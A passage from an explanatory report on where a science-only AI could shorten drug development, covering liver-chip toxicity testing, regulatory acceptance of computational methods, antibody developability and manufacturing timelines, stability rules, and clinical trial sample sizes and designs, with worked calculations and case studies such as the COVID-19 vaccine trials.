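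Researchers can make tests more realistic by not splitting similar molecules between the training and test data. For some of its tests, *Mol-JEPA* (2026) grouped compounds with a Tanimoto threshold of 0.65 and put each whole group in one set or the other. It also used data from recent blind challenges, including one with nine properties measured on entirely new compounds. Most of these properties concern how the body handles a drug, which affects toxicity but doesn't directly measure it.

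### The liver-chip study

Liver damage is the most common type of toxicity behind drug withdrawals, at 21%, according to *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) tested 27 drugs on 870 chips, in the largest published evaluation of an organ chip at the time. The people who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which. The team included employees of Emulate, the company that makes the chip.

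Each chip contained four types of human liver cell. The team dosed the chips for about a week and looked for damaged cells, leaked enzymes and reduced production of albumin, a liver protein. For each drug, they divided the lowest concentration that harmed the cells by the highest concentration normally found in patients' blood. A low ratio means a small margin of safety, so the team flagged drugs whose ratio fell below a cut-off.

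They tested 18 of the drugs on cells from two donors. With a cut-off of 50, which earlier researchers had used for another liver test, the chips flagged 12 of the 15 toxic drugs, a sensitivity of 80%. The team then corrected for the share of each drug that sticks to proteins in the blood and has no effect. With this correction and a cut-off of 375, the chips flagged 13 of the 15 toxic drugs, a sensitivity of 87%, and none of the three safe drugs, a specificity of 100%.

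Three safe drugs are far too few to establish that. A test that wrongly flagged a third of all safe drugs would still clear all three about 30% of the time. The sensitivity is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 96%. The team also chose the 375 cut-off to get the best result on these same drugs, so the test may do less well on new ones.

All the toxic drugs had reached human trials after animal studies, so the chips detected toxicity in drugs that animal studies had not stopped. For the same reason, the study can't show how often a chip would miss a drug that animal studies would have stopped.

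Preparing a chip and finishing the test takes about two weeks. An AI could choose better concentrations or find patterns in the images, but the cells still need time to grow and respond.

### Where regulators already accept computation

Regulators rely on software most clearly for impurities, the traces of other chemicals left over from making a drug. Under the ICH's M7 guideline, a company can treat an impurity as non-mutagenic if two programs, one based on expert rules and the other on statistics, find no structural alert. Human experts can review and overrule the results.

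Using two programs reduces the number of mutagens missed but produces more false alarms. Suppose their mistakes are independent. If each program misses 20% of mutagens, only 4% get past both. If each wrongly flags 15% of harmless impurities, about 28% are flagged by at least one. But the programs may tend to miss the same mutagens, and then more than 4% get past both.

When the software finds an alert in an impurity, the company can run a bacterial test or keep the impurity below a very low limit. According to ICH, the bacterial test result takes precedence over the software's prediction. The drug itself still has to go through the usual laboratory tests. A bacterial test takes only days or weeks, so replacing it saves work but rarely shortens the whole project by much.

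The ICH also lets companies skip some much longer studies. Companies have traditionally tested drugs meant for long-term use on two rodent species to see whether the drugs cause cancer. In August 2022, the ICH finalised S1B(R1), an addition to its guideline on these tests, as Eglovitch (2022) reported in *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum*. For some drugs, it lets companies replace the two-year rat study with a weight-of-evidence case, which combines what is known about the drug's target, its effects on hormones and the immune system, any damage it does to genes, and what shorter studies found in animals' tissues.

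A science-only AI could do much of this analysis. But the company would still need the results of the shorter animal studies and would have to persuade regulators that the evidence was strong enough.

### Why dropping a two-year study may save no time

The evidence for a weight-of-evidence case is generally available by the end of phase 2, according to *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (2023). The rat study would otherwise run alongside phase 3, because the company doesn't normally need the results until it applies to sell the drug.

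Suppose phase 3 and the preparation of the application take 36 months, and the rat study takes 30 months including the analysis. If both start together, the company can apply after 36 months with or without the rat study, so dropping the study saves money and animals but not time.

If other improvements cut the phase 3 work to 18 months, the rat study would become the bottleneck, and dropping it would save 12 months. The weight-of-evidence approach could therefore matter more in future. The gain would be smaller for some serious diseases, where regulators already allow companies to finish studies of whether a drug causes cancer after approval.

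A toxic result can delay development by far more than the length of the study that finds it. If a candidate fails near the end of the 12-month programme in the earlier example, the company may have to start again with another compound. Predicting the failure and rejecting the candidate at the start could save most of a year, even if every remaining animal study took as long as before. Failures during human trials have a larger effect, which is covered in the estimate of total time after the six cases.

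### The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

On 10 April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which proposed using more computer models, organ chips and other laboratory methods. The agency wants animal studies to become the exception within three to five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The FDA began with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs.

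One argument for the plan is the case of TGN1412, an antibody that caused no harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 six volunteers took it, and all developed a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes. The antibody's target works differently in humans and monkeys. In its 2026 progress report on the plan, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies*, the FDA says tests on human blood and immune cells can predict such reactions. But a paper the report cites found that whole-blood versions of these tests predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

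The clearest change came in December 2025, when the FDA issued draft guidance on antibodies. Companies can now often replace a six-month monkey study with a three-month study and a risk assessment, and sometimes they need no monkeys. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million, or about 1% of the $650–750 million it costs to develop an antibody. The change saves time only if the company would otherwise have had to wait for the six-month results.

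By April 2026 a liver chip had reached the final stages of the FDA's process for approving new development tools. The FDA had also approved its first AI tool for drug development, but that tool scores liver biopsies in clinical trials and doesn't predict toxicity.

On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations, to make clear that non-animal methods can count. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The FDA also launched a database with 25 examples of how companies have used the newer methods.

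Validated alternatives to animal tests exist for only some types of harm. The FDA lists skin sensitisation and mutagenic impurities among those that have them, and chronic toxicity and harm to a developing fetus among those that don't. Companies that sell a drug in several countries may also still have to run an animal study for one regulator that another no longer requires. In *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, the regulatory affairs society RAPS reports that outside experts say the plan has already made a difference but that wider use and international agreement will be difficult.

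### Sparse data and rare reactions

A better model can't make up for all the missing data on how drugs harm people. Companies usually stop developing a drug once it looks dangerous, so few people take the most toxic compounds. Much of the animal data is also private. The FDA has started work on an open database of toxicity results, but the database still needs data-sharing agreements, which a science-only AI couldn't negotiate.

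Even the known cases can be hard to label. The antibiotic levofloxacin was one of the two drugs labeled toxic that the liver chips still missed after the correction. One severity scale rates it a high concern for liver damage, but Ewart and colleagues cite a report that such damage affects fewer than one person in a million. Relabeling it as safe would raise the chips' sensitivity from 87% to 93% with the same measurements.

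The other missed drug was tacrine, which is more toxic to people with certain genetic variants. The team did not know whether its two donors had these variants. If one person in ten carries a variant, the chance that at least one of the donors has it is only 19%.

Some harm depends on what else a patient is taking. Two drugs that each raise serotonin, a chemical messenger, can be dangerous together, and a model that analyzes only one molecule at a time will miss this. *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us* (2026) identifies such gaps, though it studied only 500 molecules. It also points out that the Tox21 tests don't measure the enzymes that aspirin blocks, so training a model on more Tox21 results wouldn't help it predict the harm aspirin causes by blocking them.

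A few safety questions concern behaviour. Companies have to consider whether people might abuse a drug that acts on the brain. A science-only AI could predict whether the drug binds to the same receptor as an opioid, but people would have to judge how patients are likely to misuse it.

Human trials are also too small to detect very rare reactions. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. Raising that chance to 95% would require giving the drug to about 30,000 people. An AI might identify a plausible mechanism earlier, but doctors may be able to confirm the danger only after the drug is in wide use.

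## Checking whether an antibody drug can be manufactured

An antibody drug is a protein that binds tightly to one target in the body, such as a virus or a molecule on a tumour cell. More than 200 are on the market and nearly 1,400 are in clinical development, according to van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues in *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes*. The molecule is too large for chemists to build economically from simple ingredients, so companies put its gene into living cells, usually hamster cells, and purify the antibody the cells release. Getting from the gene to an application for a first human trial typically takes 12 to 15 months. Much of that time is spent growing cells and waiting for test results, and very little of it involves predicting what people will do.

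### Good binders that make bad products

An antibody can bind its target well and still be useless as a drug. It may stick to copies of itself and form clumps, which can provoke an immune reaction. It may break down in storage, or the cells used to make it may produce too little. A solution of it may also be too thick to inject. A 300 mg dose in a 2 ml syringe needs a concentration of 150 mg/ml, at which some antibody solutions become very viscous. The force needed to push a liquid through a given needle at a given speed is proportional to its viscosity.

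Companies often have tens to thousands of early candidates and must choose one to manufacture, as *Assessing developability early in the discovery process for novel biologics* explains. They test small samples for developability, meaning how easily they could turn an antibody into a stable product. The historical baseline comes from Jain and colleagues, who in 2017 ran 12 laboratory tests on 137 antibodies that were approved or in clinical trials. *Interaction of clinical-stage antibodies with heme predicts their physiochemical and binding qualities* describes the tests, which fall into six groups.

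| Property | Number of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | How much antibody a standard type of cell produces |
| Resistance to heat | 1 | The temperature at which the protein unfolds |
| Stability in storage | 1 | Changes during storage at 40°C |
| Self-association | 2 | How strongly copies attract each other on gold nanoparticles |
| Unwanted binding | 4 | How much the antibody sticks to proteins from hamster cells |
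| Hydrophobicity (a tendency to avoid water) | 3 | How long the antibody clings to a water-repelling material |

These results give companies a reference range on each test for new candidates. A single result outside its range is weak evidence of a problem. If each range excluded the worst tenth of antibodies and the 12 results were independent, a randomly chosen antibody would have a 72% chance of failing at least one test and a 34% chance of failing at least two. In practice the tests measure overlapping properties, so a real weakness tends to appear in several. *Current advances in biopharmaceutical informatics* notes that any such screening will reject some antibodies that would have made excellent drugs.

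Designers can sometimes repair a weak candidate. *Improvement of Biophysical Properties and Affinity of a Human Anti-L1CAM Therapeutic Antibody* describes how a team used computational methods to design 20 variants of a cancer antibody, then made and tested them. One variant, with six changed amino acids, clumped less, bound its target more strongly and was easier to produce than the original. Cells in a 50-litre tank made 6.6 grams of it per litre.

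### Predicting the test results from a sequence

A model that could predict these properties from an antibody's amino acid sequence would let a company screen millions of designs before making any. In late 2025 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a competition to test such models. The 113 teams that entered received data on 246 clinical antibodies and had to predict five properties of 80 others, whose results Ginkgo kept hidden.

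Ginkgo scored them by Spearman's correlation, ρ, which compares the predicted ranking with the measured one:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of antibodies and d is the difference between an antibody's predicted and measured ranks. If a model ranks five antibodies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the laboratory ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

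Before the final round, teams could check their models by cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the 246 antibodies, predicting the rest, and repeating this until every antibody has a prediction.

| Property | Best model's ρ in cross-validation | Its ρ on the 80 hidden antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Resistance to heat | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Self-association | 0.65 | About 0.35 |
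| Unwanted binding | 0.56 | About 0.35 |
| Yield | 0.64 | 0.31 |

If the predictions and measurements are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.71 means that the model picks the better of two antibodies about 76% of the time. At 0.35 it does so about 62% of the time, which isn't much better than chance. With only 80 antibodies, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.5.

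Three of the five scores fell sharply on the hidden antibodies. Ginkgo had chosen these for diversity from a database of natural human antibodies, so they differed from the clinical antibodies the models had learned from. Van Niekerk and colleagues concluded that the models weren't reliable enough for real decisions and that the field needs larger, standardised datasets more than new kinds of model. Ginkgo paid for the work and produces data of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, which draws on 32 studies, also found that protein models can't yet predict developability consistently.

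*Multi-Assay Antibody Developability Prediction with Shared Structure-Language Representations* (November 2026) improved some of the scores. It reported correlations of 0.60 for self-association and 0.49 for unwanted binding, compared with 0.51 and 0.36 for a simpler model that used the same representation of the sequence. Its best score for hydrophobicity was 0.53, below the 0.65 of an older method based on physical and chemical descriptors. These are all cross-validation scores on Ginkgo's 246 antibodies, and such scores proved too optimistic in the competition.

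Weak predictions also limit automated design. *Guided Generation for Developable Antibodies* (2025) uses such predictions to steer a program that generates new antibody sequences. At each step, the program scores several unfinished sequences and keeps the best. But the scoring models had cross-validated correlations of only 0.17 for yield and 0.10 for purity, so the steering would be close to random for those two properties.

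Some of the models in the competition are called protein language models, but their "language" is amino acid sequences. Even the strictest ban would therefore allow them, along with the specialised toxicity models.

### From the gene to trial material

The main account of the next steps comes from Tan, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Further accelerating biologics development from DNA to IND*. They work at WuXi Biologics, which develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. (An IND is the application to start human trials in the United States.)

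Engineers first insert the antibody's gene into many cells. Some of these cells produce far more antibody than others, so they select a good one and grow a clone, a population descended from that single cell. A clone makes it easier to keep the product consistent. The engineers then check that the clone stays productive over at least 60 doublings, which can take about three months at a day and a half per doubling.

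The engineers freeze samples of the chosen clone as a master cell bank. Before those cells can enter the factory, laboratories test them for bacteria and viruses. The slowest test takes seven to eight weeks, including 28 days in which other living cells are exposed to the sample.

During process development, the company finds the nutrients and conditions that give the best yield and works out how to purify the antibody. A typical purification process removes the cells and debris, passes the liquid through up to three columns that separate the antibody from impurities, inactivates any viruses, filters them out and concentrates the product. The company also has to measure how well these steps remove viruses. If one step lets through one virus in 10,000 and an independent step lets through one in 100,000, together they let through one in a billion.

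Making a batch takes time even when the process is ready. If a frozen vial holds 10 million cells and a 2,000-litre tank needs half a million cells per millilitre to start, the cells have to multiply 100,000-fold, which takes about 17 doublings. At a day and a half per doubling, it takes about 25 days to grow enough cells to start production in the tank. The finished batch must then pass purity and safety tests before it can be released.

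| Step | Usual time | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the clone stays productive | About 3 months | 30 doublings instead of 60, or no check |
| Virus test on the cell bank | 7–8 weeks | About 2 weeks, using genetic sequencing |
| Safety tests on the unpurified harvest | About 4 months | Less than 2 months |
| Measuring how well purification removes viruses | About 4 months | Less than 2 months |
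| Whole process, from gene to trial application | 12–15 months | 6 months with a clone; about 3 with mixed cells |

Many of these steps overlap, so their durations add up to more than the total.

### How the COVID-19 antibodies went faster

The fastest COVID-19 programmes made the antibody for the first human trials from a mixed pool of cells and selected a clone later. Lilly went from inserting the gene to its first trial in less than two months, a process that traditionally takes 17 months. Regeneron started trials 56 days after choosing its antibodies.

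Regulators accepted mixed cells for human trials because of the emergency, but they also had some evidence to rely on. Companies had used antibody from such pools in animal studies for years, and had found that antibody from a later clone could match it closely. AstraZeneca also skipped checking whether its clone stayed productive, accepting that manufacturing might cost more if the cells couldn't keep multiplying long enough to fill larger tanks.

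Experience with earlier antibodies also saved time. Regeneron chose purification settings in only a few days, between its first research batch and the batch for animal studies. Bristol Myers Squibb finished a later set of cell-culture studies in four months instead of the usual year. Tan and colleagues do not list AI among the methods for any of these companies. Most of the time savings came from overlapping tasks, reusing established processes and accepting more financial risk.

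Some of this has continued since the emergency. Between January 2020 and June 2023, WuXi Biologics ran 31 programmes for other diseases with planned timelines of six to ten months. These programmes still needed a clone for the first trial. Tan and colleagues think six months could become routine, although they work for a company that sells this service. At that speed, the animal safety studies, which partly overlap with this work, can become the bottleneck.

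### Using heat to speed up ageing

Companies also have to know how long the antibody lasts. They can speed up its ageing by storing samples at higher temperatures. *USP Chapter <1049.1> Stability Studies for Biotechnological and Biological Products* gives the usual temperatures as 5°C or below for long-term storage, 25 or 30°C for accelerated tests, and 37 or 40°C for stress tests.

The Arrhenius equation describes how the rate of a chemical reaction, k, depends on temperature:

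k = A × e^(−E/RT)

T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), A is a constant for the reaction, and E is its activation energy, the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. The ratio of the rates at two temperatures is therefore

k₂/k₁ = e^((E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

Assume that an antibody degrades by a reaction with an activation energy of 100,000 joules per mole. Moving it from a refrigerator at 5°C (278.15 K) to a room at 25°C (298.15 K) gives

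(100,000/8.314) × (1/278.15 − 1/298.15) = 2.90

and e^2.90 is about 18. The antibody would degrade 18 times as fast, so 40 days at 25°C would cause as much damage as two years in the refrigerator. At 40°C it would degrade 126 times as fast, and the same damage would take less than six days.

The answer depends heavily on the activation energy, E. If E were 80,000 joules per mole, 40 days at 25°C would represent only 13 months in the refrigerator. Companies can estimate E by testing at several temperatures, but an antibody can degrade in more than one way, and heat may speed up a different kind of degradation from the one that matters in the refrigerator.

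For example, suppose one reaction damages 1% of the antibody per year in a refrigerator at 5°C and has an activation energy of 50,000 joules per mole. Another damages only 0.01% per year but has an activation energy of 150,000. At 40°C the first runs about 11 times as fast and the second about 1,400 times as fast, so together they damage about 25% per year. The second reaction causes more than half of that damage, but only about 1% of the damage at 5°C. An analyst who assumed a single reaction with an activation energy of 100,000 would divide the 25% by 126 and predict 0.2% damage per year at 5°C, about a fifth of the true figure. A science-only AI could model the reactions separately, but it would need measurements to find out which ones occur.

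### What the stability rules require

RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) reports that the ICH published its new Q1 guideline on stability testing on 26 November 2026 and that regulators can now put it into effect. The guideline replaces several older ones, including a separate one for biological products such as antibodies. FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025) contains the full April 2025 draft, to which the ICH later made several changes.

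Under the draft, companies normally need real-time data from three batches, covering the whole proposed period, to set the shelf life of a biological drug. To claim two years, a company would have to store samples for two years. Companies can't use accelerated tests to set the shelf life, but they can use them to find out whether a few warm days during shipping would cause harm, to compare batches after a process change, and to understand how the drug degrades.

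The draft is more flexible for drugs made by chemical synthesis. If such a drug is stable at room temperature, 12 months of real-time data can support a shelf life of 24 months. For biological drugs, a similar extension applies mainly to well-understood bulk material stored frozen. The company can claim up to one and a half times the period it has tested, but no more than 12 extra months. For the finished biological product, the draft encourages companies to seek regulators' agreement first.

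Companies can also propose a shelf life based on more advanced modelling, and this is where a science-only AI could most clearly help. Companies would have to justify the model to regulators and keep testing real samples after approval. The Association for Accessible Medicines, a trade group, asked for clearer guidance on shelf-life data for biological drugs (RAPS, 2025), so the final rules may differ from the draft on this point.

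These waits rarely delay the first human trial. The draft doesn't apply directly to material for clinical trials, and a company can keep ageing samples while the trial runs. The waits matter more when the company applies to sell the drug. If the three main batches are smaller than production scale, the company also needs at least six months of data from production batches. A company that makes its first production batch just as its last trial ends could wait six months for stability data alone. Better engineering analysis would help it settle the manufacturing process earlier, which could avoid this delay.

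### Sorting the work

| Step | Main kind of time | What a science-only AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developability screening | Technical work and short laboratory tests | Rank candidates and suggest changes |
| Selecting and checking a clone | Physical waiting time | Predict which clones will stay productive |
| Process development and purification | Technical work and experiments | Choose better conditions with fewer trial runs |
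| Making batches | Physical waiting time | Spot problems early |
| Virus and batch-release tests | Mostly physical waiting time | Analyse the results |
| Stability testing | Physical waiting time, with minimum periods in the rules | Model how the antibody degrades |
| Preparing the trial application | Technical work | Draft documents and check the data |

People still have to book factory time, persuade regulators to accept a new method, and decide how large an injection patients should have to tolerate. Once people have set the maximum injection volume and force, designing an antibody that meets those limits is technical work.

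As a rough guess, two months of a 12-month programme are analysis on the critical path, which makes the technical share about 17%. Instant analysis would then cut the programme to ten months, making it 1.2 times as fast. The accelerated schedule at WuXi Biologics would save six months without a science-only AI. In that schedule, identifying the final clone alone takes two and a half months, and much of the remaining time is spent making and testing batches.

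As with toxicity, better predictions would save more time when they prevented a late failure. Suppose one candidate in ten is found after eight months to clump too badly to use, and the company has to start again with another. Catching every such candidate at the start would save each affected programme eight months, though the average saving across all programmes would be only 0.8 months.

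## Designing and running a clinical trial

Once a company has animal safety data and a batch of the drug, it has to show that the drug works in people. Designing a clinical trial means deciding who can take part, how many people to recruit, what they will receive and which result will count as success. Running it means finding those people, treating them and waiting for the results. Most of the design is statistics and medicine, which a science-only AI could do quickly. Running the trial takes much longer, and how long depends partly on whether people agree to join, take the drug and stay until the end.

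### How many people a trial needs

In the simplest kind of trial, chance decides who gets the new treatment and who gets a placebo or the usual treatment, and researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups. Outcomes vary from person to person, so a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the trial should be able to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. Many accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. Then z₁ is 1.96, z₂ is 0.84, and (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

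*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of SELF, a trial that compared two treatments for shoulder pain. Its researchers wanted to detect a difference of 10 points on a 100-point scale. They first assumed a standard deviation of 24 points, which required 91 people per group. A pilot study then suggested that the true figure was about 17, which cut the number to 45 per group.

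The researchers could reduce it again because a patient's score at the start helps to predict the score three months later, whichever treatment the patient gets. The correlation, r, was 0.5. A predictor with correlation r accounts for a share r² of the variance in outcomes, and statisticians can subtract that part before they compare the groups. The remaining variance is (1 − r²)σ², and since n is proportional to the variance,

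adjusted n = (1 − r²) × n

With a correlation of r = 0.5, the trial needs a quarter fewer people, so SELF needed only 34 per group. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of people needed by 9%, and a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it by about half.

Trials can reduce the number of participants they need without AI by measuring patients at the start and adjusting for those measurements. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between starting and later measurements from 20 trials, and the average was 0.50, so this adjustment often saves about a quarter of the participants. *Relieving distressed caregivers (ReDiCare study)*, a trial of support for informal caregivers, used it to go from 282 participants to 216. A better predictor saves only what it adds beyond this adjustment. If an AI raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6, the trial would shrink by a further 15%, since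 (1 − 0.6²)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.64/0.75, or about 0.85.

### Predictors made by AI

An AI model can combine many baseline measurements into one predictor, called a prognostic score. Statisticians train the model on data from people who received a placebo or standard care in earlier trials, and it predicts how each new participant would do without the new drug. Unlearn, a company that sells such models, calls the full prediction a digital twin. The trial keeps its real control group, and the statisticians adjust for the score as they would for a starting pain score.

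A poor model doesn't bias the result, because chance still decides who gets the drug. In a large trial, the adjustment can't reduce precision either, according to *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020). It may just save very little. Siegfried (2021), in *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials*, derived a formula for this:

adjusted n = (1 − R²ρ²) × n

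R² is the share of the variation the score explains in historical data, and ρ is the correlation between the model's score and the true score. If R² is 0.25 and ρ is 0.8, the saving falls from 25% to 16%.

The clearest test so far used AWARE, a completed phase 2 trial of the drug tilavonemab in 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. In *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions with the patients' outcomes after 96 weeks. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.31 on two dementia scales. The team, which included employees of Unlearn and the drug company AbbVie, concluded that such a trial could be 5–10% smaller. It would need to recruit 23 to 45 fewer people, but each participant would still need 96 weeks of treatment.

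Larger savings are possible. Based on another reanalysis, Unlearn estimates that an ordinary Alzheimer's trial would need 23% more participants to match one that used its model, which could add five months to enrolment. In cancer trials, precision often depends on the number of deaths rather than participants. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) describes a score trained on one cancer trial that reduced the variance in another by about 18%. With 20% less variance, researchers could analyse a trial after about 20% fewer deaths, possibly months sooner.

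These were all reanalyses of finished trials. Companies have begun to use the models in new trials, but on a small scale. One example is PIONEER-ALS, which gave its first dose in February 2026, according to Unlearn's *How VectorY built interpretability into PIONEER-ALS*. The trial has only 12 participants and no control group, and the predictions are part of an exploratory analysis.

### What regulators allow

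The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted Unlearn's method for phase 2 and 3 trials whose outcomes are measured on a continuous scale. Under the EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), a company can in principle recruit fewer people, but it must allow for the model predicting outcomes less accurately than expected and keep the trial large enough for its other purposes. The company should also justify using the model instead of simpler predictors. The EMA did not approve any general procedure for building the models, and it warned that old data may stop predicting outcomes when the usual treatment for a disease changes.

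The US FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) lets companies adjust for baseline predictors if they specify the method before they see any comparison between the groups. The guidance doesn't cover machine learning. Fisher (2024), in *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology*, quotes the agency as later saying that Unlearn's method didn't appear to deviate from the guidance. The FDA also warned that a company may overestimate the benefit of adjusting, and recommended calculating the sample size as if there were no adjustment in most cases. A company that follows this advice gets a more precise result, but its trial takes just as long.

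A more radical idea is to replace the control group with the model's predictions, which could halve the number of people to recruit in a trial with two equal groups. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) explains why this is risky. Suppose a model trained on old data predicts that patients without the drug will lose 5 points on a memory test, but they would now lose only 4 because general care has improved. If patients on a useless drug also lose 4, the drug appears to save a point. Without a real control group, the trial's own data can't reveal the mistake. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI and a set of principles it published with the EMA in 2026 explain how to decide what evidence a model needs, but Yang notes that neither endorses a particular use of digital twins.

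### Designs that finish sooner

An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial while it is running, following rules they set in advance. They may stop early if the drug clearly works or clearly doesn't, drop a weak dose, or go from phase 2 to phase 3 without a break. This shortens the trial when the early results are decisive. But each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers test a useless drug at the 5% level five times as the data build up, they have about a 14% chance of at least one, so each look needs a stricter threshold. A science-only AI could set those thresholds and simulate thousands of versions of the trial to find the best rules.

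Platform trials test several drugs against one control group. With 100 people per group, four separate trials would need 800 people, whereas a platform trial of the same four drugs would need 500, which shortens recruitment. Researchers can also add drugs later without new hospitals or contracts, which shortens start-up.

A surrogate endpoint shortens follow-up by replacing the outcome patients care about, such as survival, with an earlier measurement, such as tumour shrinkage. I-SPY 2, a platform trial in high-risk breast cancer, measures whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery, which researchers learn within months. It also assigns more new patients to the drugs that seem to be working. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, several treatments have gone on from I-SPY 2 to further testing. Such designs don't need AI, but they can easily use its predictions.

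Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to prevent deaths. When researchers counted deaths in a trial called CAST, they found that patients on these drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo. An AI with a better understanding of biology might find more reliable surrogates, but confirming that a surrogate predicts the real outcome requires data from past trials that measured both.

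### The COVID-19 vaccine trials

Few medical products have gone from design to use as quickly as the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence of their vaccine. BioNTech began designing its candidates later that month.

| Date in 2020 | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
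|---|---|---|
| First human trial begins | Late April | 16 March |
| Final phase begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| First result from the final phase | 9 November | 16 November |
| US emergency authorisation | 11 December | 18 December |

Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days, less than 1% of the 342 days between the release of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorisation. Those two days understate the work behind the design, because scientists had already spent years learning how to deliver RNA and stabilise the protein that the vaccine copies. A science-only AI might have shortened that earlier research, but in 2020 it could have saved only the two days of design.

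The final phases needed infections. Pfizer planned its main analysis for when 164 participants had caught COVID-19, and Moderna for 151. Pfizer first planned for 30,000 participants and then expanded the trial to about 44,000, as *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* recounts. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people at 99 US sites. The time it takes to collect enough cases is roughly

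time = cases needed / (people on placebo × infection rate × (2 − vaccine efficacy))

The last factor accounts for cases in both groups when the groups are the same size. In Pfizer's placebo group, people were falling ill at a rate of about 73 per 1,000 per year. With 20,000 people on placebo and an efficacy of 95%, that rate would produce about 128 cases a month across both groups. The trial would reach 164 cases in less than six weeks after everyone was fully vaccinated. At a tenth of that rate, it would take almost 13 months.

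Pfizer had planned for a rate of only about 13 per 1,000, but the pandemic worsened that autumn. Its final analysis had 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, and Moderna's had 196, with 185 in the placebo group. The FDA also wanted half the participants to have at least two months of safety data after their last dose. Pfizer had enough cases and enough safety data in November, so even more infections would not have helped much.

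Companies removed other delays by overlapping stages of the work. Pfizer ran its three phases as one combined trial, which began on 29 April, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. Pfizer and Moderna both made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. This would normally be too risky, but the US government had paid for much of Moderna's development and agreed in July to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine succeeded. The FDA then took three weeks to authorise Pfizer's vaccine, whereas a normal review takes most of a year.

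Later data confirmed the quick result. *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase* reports that by 26 March 2021, 744 people in Moderna's placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 55 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 93%. However, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that giving the vaccine to people in the placebo groups made a long-term comparison impossible.

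A science-only AI could have calculated the number of cases needed, but predicting which cities would have the most infections requires predicting whom people will meet and whether they will follow the rules. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have removed the wait for cases, but whether to do that is an ethical decision.

### How RECOVERY enrolled people so fast

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. By 16 June, when they announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives, they had enrolled more than 11,500 people at over 175 hospitals. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those given usual care.

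RECOVERY's organisers asked very little of busy hospital staff. Doctors used a short consent form and entered a few details on a website, which assigned the treatment at random. They normally filled in only one more form, when the patient left hospital, died or reached day 28. National health records supplied much of the remaining information. There was no placebo to make, and because it was a platform trial, one group on usual care served as the comparison for several drugs.

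Most of this speed came from people. The country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part, reviewers approved the trial within days, and one national health service covered every site. The main outcome, death, also suited a simple trial because staff can record it reliably without special training, and knowing which treatment a patient received can't change the record. A trial of a drug for pain or depression would need a placebo, because patients who know they are getting the new drug may report feeling better. A science-only AI could still help other trials copy RECOVERY's simple design by identifying blood tests and hospital visits that aren't needed to answer the trial's question.

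### Finding patients and keeping them

Outside an emergency, recruitment is often slow. It can take up to 30% of a trial's timeline, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry’s Future*. The length of this stage is roughly

months = people needed / (sites × eligible patients per site per month × share who agree)

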